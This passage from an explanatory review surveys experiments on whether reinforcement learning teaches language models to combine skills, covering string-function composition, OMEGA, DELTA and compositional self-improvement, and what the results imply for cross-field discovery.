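Researchers could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same number of problems, giving one copy problems that a shortcut can solve and the other problems that it can't, and tracking how often each copy uses the general procedure. If the explanation is right, only the copy trained without a shortcut will learn to handle new combinations. The explanation would be wrong if both copies learned to, or if neither did even though the general procedure had been tried and rewarded.

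An experiment by Microsoft researchers comes close to part of this. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the steps from the end. Within about 40 RL updates, a model that had seen both methods used at random learned to pick the right one for each problem. Its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps eventually rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model that had seen only the forward method hardly improved at finding the starting number, going from 10.7% to 11.0%.

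RL was very good at matching known methods to types of problem, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but it did not discover the missing method. The experiment can't show whether the forward method displaced a better one or the model never tried anything else.

### Learning to join two functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled which skills a model had before it learned to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by sorting it or removing repeated neighbours, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function does by imitating about 116,000 correct solutions. It then trained with RL, seeing only the functions' names, so it had to apply them from memory.

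One copy practised single functions and another practised pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The researchers used separate groups of functions for RL and testing, so neither copy had practised any of the tested combinations.

The copy that practised single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, but less than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. The copy that practised pairs solved 64% of pairs. It also solved about 30% of three-function chains and 15% of four-function chains, which it had never practised, compared with 5% and 1% before. On chains of five, its lead over the model before RL grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yue's group had found the opposite pattern on ordinary benchmarks, where the model before RL catches up as attempts increase.

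A third copy learned to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs. It scored only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, so the reward had an effect beyond that of the choice of problems.

Yuan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the mistakes on chains of three functions. Before RL on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by applying one function and stopping. After the training, none of the answers ignored it, and the most common mistake was an error within a single function.

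RL may therefore have taught the model to use an ability it already partly had. Nested brackets are ordinary programming notation, so the Llama model had almost certainly seen them in pretraining. The meaningless names hid what the functions do, but not what the brackets mean. The first stage of training then consisted entirely of single-function problems, which may have taught the model to apply one function and stop. That habit is a shortcut in the earlier sense, and RL on pairs would have removed it because it fails on every pair. The RL training was still valuable, since practice on pairs of some functions carried over to longer chains of others.

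Accuracy roughly halved with each extra function. At that rate, a chain of ten functions would succeed about once in 400 attempts, though more practice on longer chains might slow the decline.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether learning to combine string functions helped with a different task. In Countdown, the player must reach a target using given numbers, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Without any RL on Countdown, it solved about 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The ability to combine skills seems to have transferred, but it helped only when the model already knew the basics of the new task.

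### Skills learned separately

A similar attempt in mathematics mostly failed. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on computer-generated problems, then tested it on three kinds of new problem.

Some test problems were harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides instead of eight. RL helped considerably with these, although the gains shrank as difficulty increased. On zebra puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had trained on and by 53 at a higher one.

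Other problems combined two skills that the model had practised separately. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. RL did not improve accuracy on this combination. Accuracy on most other combinations rose by 6 points or less, even though the separate skills often improved a lot. For example, accuracy at rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%.

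The remaining problems required a new approach. In training, for example, the model could go through the cases to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. In the test, it had to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The quick solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times. Accuracy on such problems mostly stayed near zero. On those about the rank of a matrix, it fell from 70% to 40%, while accuracy on the familiar version rose by 56 points. This is consistent with RL reinforcing a familiar method at the expense of a better one.

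Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found little combining of skills because its training never rewarded it. Their own model also combined little when it was trained only on single functions. But a later benchmark, DELTA, showed a clear counterexample.

For DELTA, described in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model trained on 1,000 problems for each of six features, including gravity, moving containers and multiple balls. The reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For a long time the model received almost no reward, but around the 200th update its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. It then also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, such as gravity and a moving container, compared with almost none before,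 even though no training problem had combined those features.

On problems with a single feature, the success rate fell to single digits at the highest difficulty. As in OMEGA, it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

### Why the results differ

Sun and colleagues attribute DELTA's better result to how programs fit together. Adding gravity to a simulation with a moving container mostly means merging two pieces of code, whereas combining two mathematical methods can require a new idea. This seems right, and it means that the word "combination" covers tasks of very different difficulty.

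| Experiment | What the model practised by RL | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single string functions | Less than 25% on pairs, almost zero on longer chains |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | 64% on pairs, about 30% on chains of three |
| OMEGA | Single mathematical skills | Mostly gains of 6 points or less |
| DELTA | Simulations with a single special feature | 60% to 70%, from almost zero |
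| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of three to five problems | No gain without earlier worked examples of two-part chains, large gains with them |

DELTA's training problems probably gave the model more practice at combining skills than the label "single feature" suggests. Even the simplest simulation has to move objects, detect collisions and calculate rebounds, so the model was already learning to write programs with several parts. A problem with one string function requires no combining. On this reading, both results fit the idea that training has to reward combining skills in some form, although nobody has tested this by removing that requirement from DELTA's problems.

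The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with Yuan's result. Krishnamurthy's model could solve the individual problems, and RL rewarded it for chaining them together, yet it learned nothing unless it had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't explain it. A likely reason is that their model started RL on harder tasks. Yuan's model practised on pairs, the shortest combinations, and its brackets were familiar from pretraining. Krishnamurthy's model started with chains of at least three problems in an unfamiliar format. If it never completed one, GRPO had nothing to reinforce, just as in Qu's experiment with five-digit strings. Krishnamurthy's model was also much smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters. Running RL on two-part chains first, without worked examples, would show whether the starting tasks were too hard.

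Studies also disagree about whether RL or imitation teaches models to combine skills. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained four models to write small programs. They found that a handful of worked examples was enough to teach combination if the examples were "irreducible", roughly meaning that no simpler program does the same job. A program that flips an image twice and then rotates it is reducible, because the rotation alone gives the same result. Ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts failed to teach combination. RL then preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

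Yuan found the reverse, with imitation failing and RL working. But Yuan's imitation data consisted of the model's own successes, some of which may have been lucky, whereas Ma and Anand chose their examples to rule out shortcuts. Both experiments showed that problems have to require the model to combine skills, which supports the shortcut explanation.

Kong and colleagues repeated Yuan's string tasks in a different arrangement and found that worked examples should include every skill in at least one combination, and that RL should then focus on combinations the examples left out. When they removed one skill from the RL problems, the model had to practise combinations that used that skill to close the gap, because practising it in isolation wasn't enough.

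If this holds more widely, a developer would have to include each skill in only a few combinations. Five combinations for each of 1,000 skills would make at most 5,000, which would take more training than teaching each skill separately but less than covering all 166 million combinations.

### Correct parts, wrong whole

A learner that has mastered every part can still make mistakes when combining them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that split a hard problem into easier ones, solve those, and use the combined answer as training data for the hard problem. This lets a model learn to combine skills without a person supplying the solutions.

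Errors in individual steps compound when the steps are combined. In one task, small models had to find routes through a series of connected rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms eventually averaged 80.9% on routes through two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. If errors are independent, a model that gets each room right 79.9% of the time will get a whole 13-room route right only about 5% of the time.

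The rule for joining can also be wrong. To add 1133 and 2244, one can add 11 + 22 and 33 + 44 and write the results side by side, which correctly gives 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the same rule joins 33 and 105 into 33105, but the answer is 3405. Both partial sums are right, but the second carries a digit into the first. Without a check for such cases, the model's training data contained more and more errors, and the model stopped improving. When the researchers discarded those cases, the model kept improving and even learned to add numbers that carry a digit across the gap.

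Discarding bad cases did not always work. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Joining the strings 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, which is longer than any run in either half. The training data never included such runs, and accuracy fell to almost zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half.

Many real combinations resemble the run of six. For instance, neither the chemist nor the lawyer could answer the patent question from their own work alone. Shin and colleagues report that even imperfect combined answers can prepare a model for RL on problems where it would otherwise rarely succeed. However, their method requires someone to specify how to split each problem, and for a new research question, finding a good split can be most of the work.

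### Distant fields

None of these experiments combines distant fields. OMEGA stays within mathematics and puzzles, and DELTA's combinations all belong to one type of simulation. Yuan's experiment comes closest, going from strings of letters to arithmetic, but its researchers say the effect has yet to be demonstrated in scientific reasoning and other natural tasks.

OMEGA cites Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which combined methods from geometry and topology, as an example of what people can do. These methods included Ricci flow, which gradually smooths out the shape of a space, and surgery, which cuts out the parts where the flow breaks down. Perelman didn't have to find this pairing among millions, because Richard Hamilton had introduced Ricci flow in 1982 and had begun to combine it with surgery in the 1990s. The hard part was making the combination work, which required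 new mathematics. Counting possible combinations therefore leaves out part of the difficulty of research, because the chosen methods still have to be made to work together.

Kong's theory gives a reason to expect that skills from distant fields are harder to combine. It guarantees success only when the training data includes the connections that a new combination needs. Textbooks contain many connections between algebra and physics, but few texts show how a result in knot theory might apply to a question about soil bacteria. A model may perform well in both subjects without having seen an example of one applied to the other.

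If a model did produce a discovery that joined distant fields, it would be hard to tell how much RL had contributed. Pretraining supplies knowledge of both fields and many examples of interdisciplinary work, and the model may also have had long reasoning, search tools and people who chose the question. A fair test would compare the same model before and after RL, with the same tools and number of attempts. It would also need a copy that had practised each field separately by RL, as Yuan's model had practised single functions. If that copy did equally well, RL had improved only the skills within each field. Such a test would be slow in science, since checking a single proposed discovery can take months.

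The test would also have to show that the combination was missing from the training data. Searching for exact phrases isn't enough, because the same idea may appear in different words, in another notation or in another field's terminology. Developers rarely publish their training text, and other models may have written much of it.

Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems. Alongside the bouncing balls, DELTA includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the researchers wrote new puzzles and invented a new text language for them. The Qwen model failed all the puzzles of one type in 128 attempts at each. It then practised with partial credit for each test its program passed, and afterwards with a pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 updates it succeeded less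 than 1% of the time, then improved abruptly until it could solve them all. The same training failed on a harder type of puzzle.

The model could not have copied those solutions from its training text, but that text may well have included the underlying ideas, because the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. The bouncing-ball problems are even closer to existing material, because people were already sharing similar programs online as an informal test of language models.

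To test whether a model can combine knowledge from two real fields, researchers could take one result from each, both published after the model's training ended, and ask a question that requires both. They would first check that the model can use each result separately. Although the results would be new, the model might already have learned the general way of connecting the two fields during training. Researchers could rule this out by inventing the rules for both fields, but the task would then be less like research.
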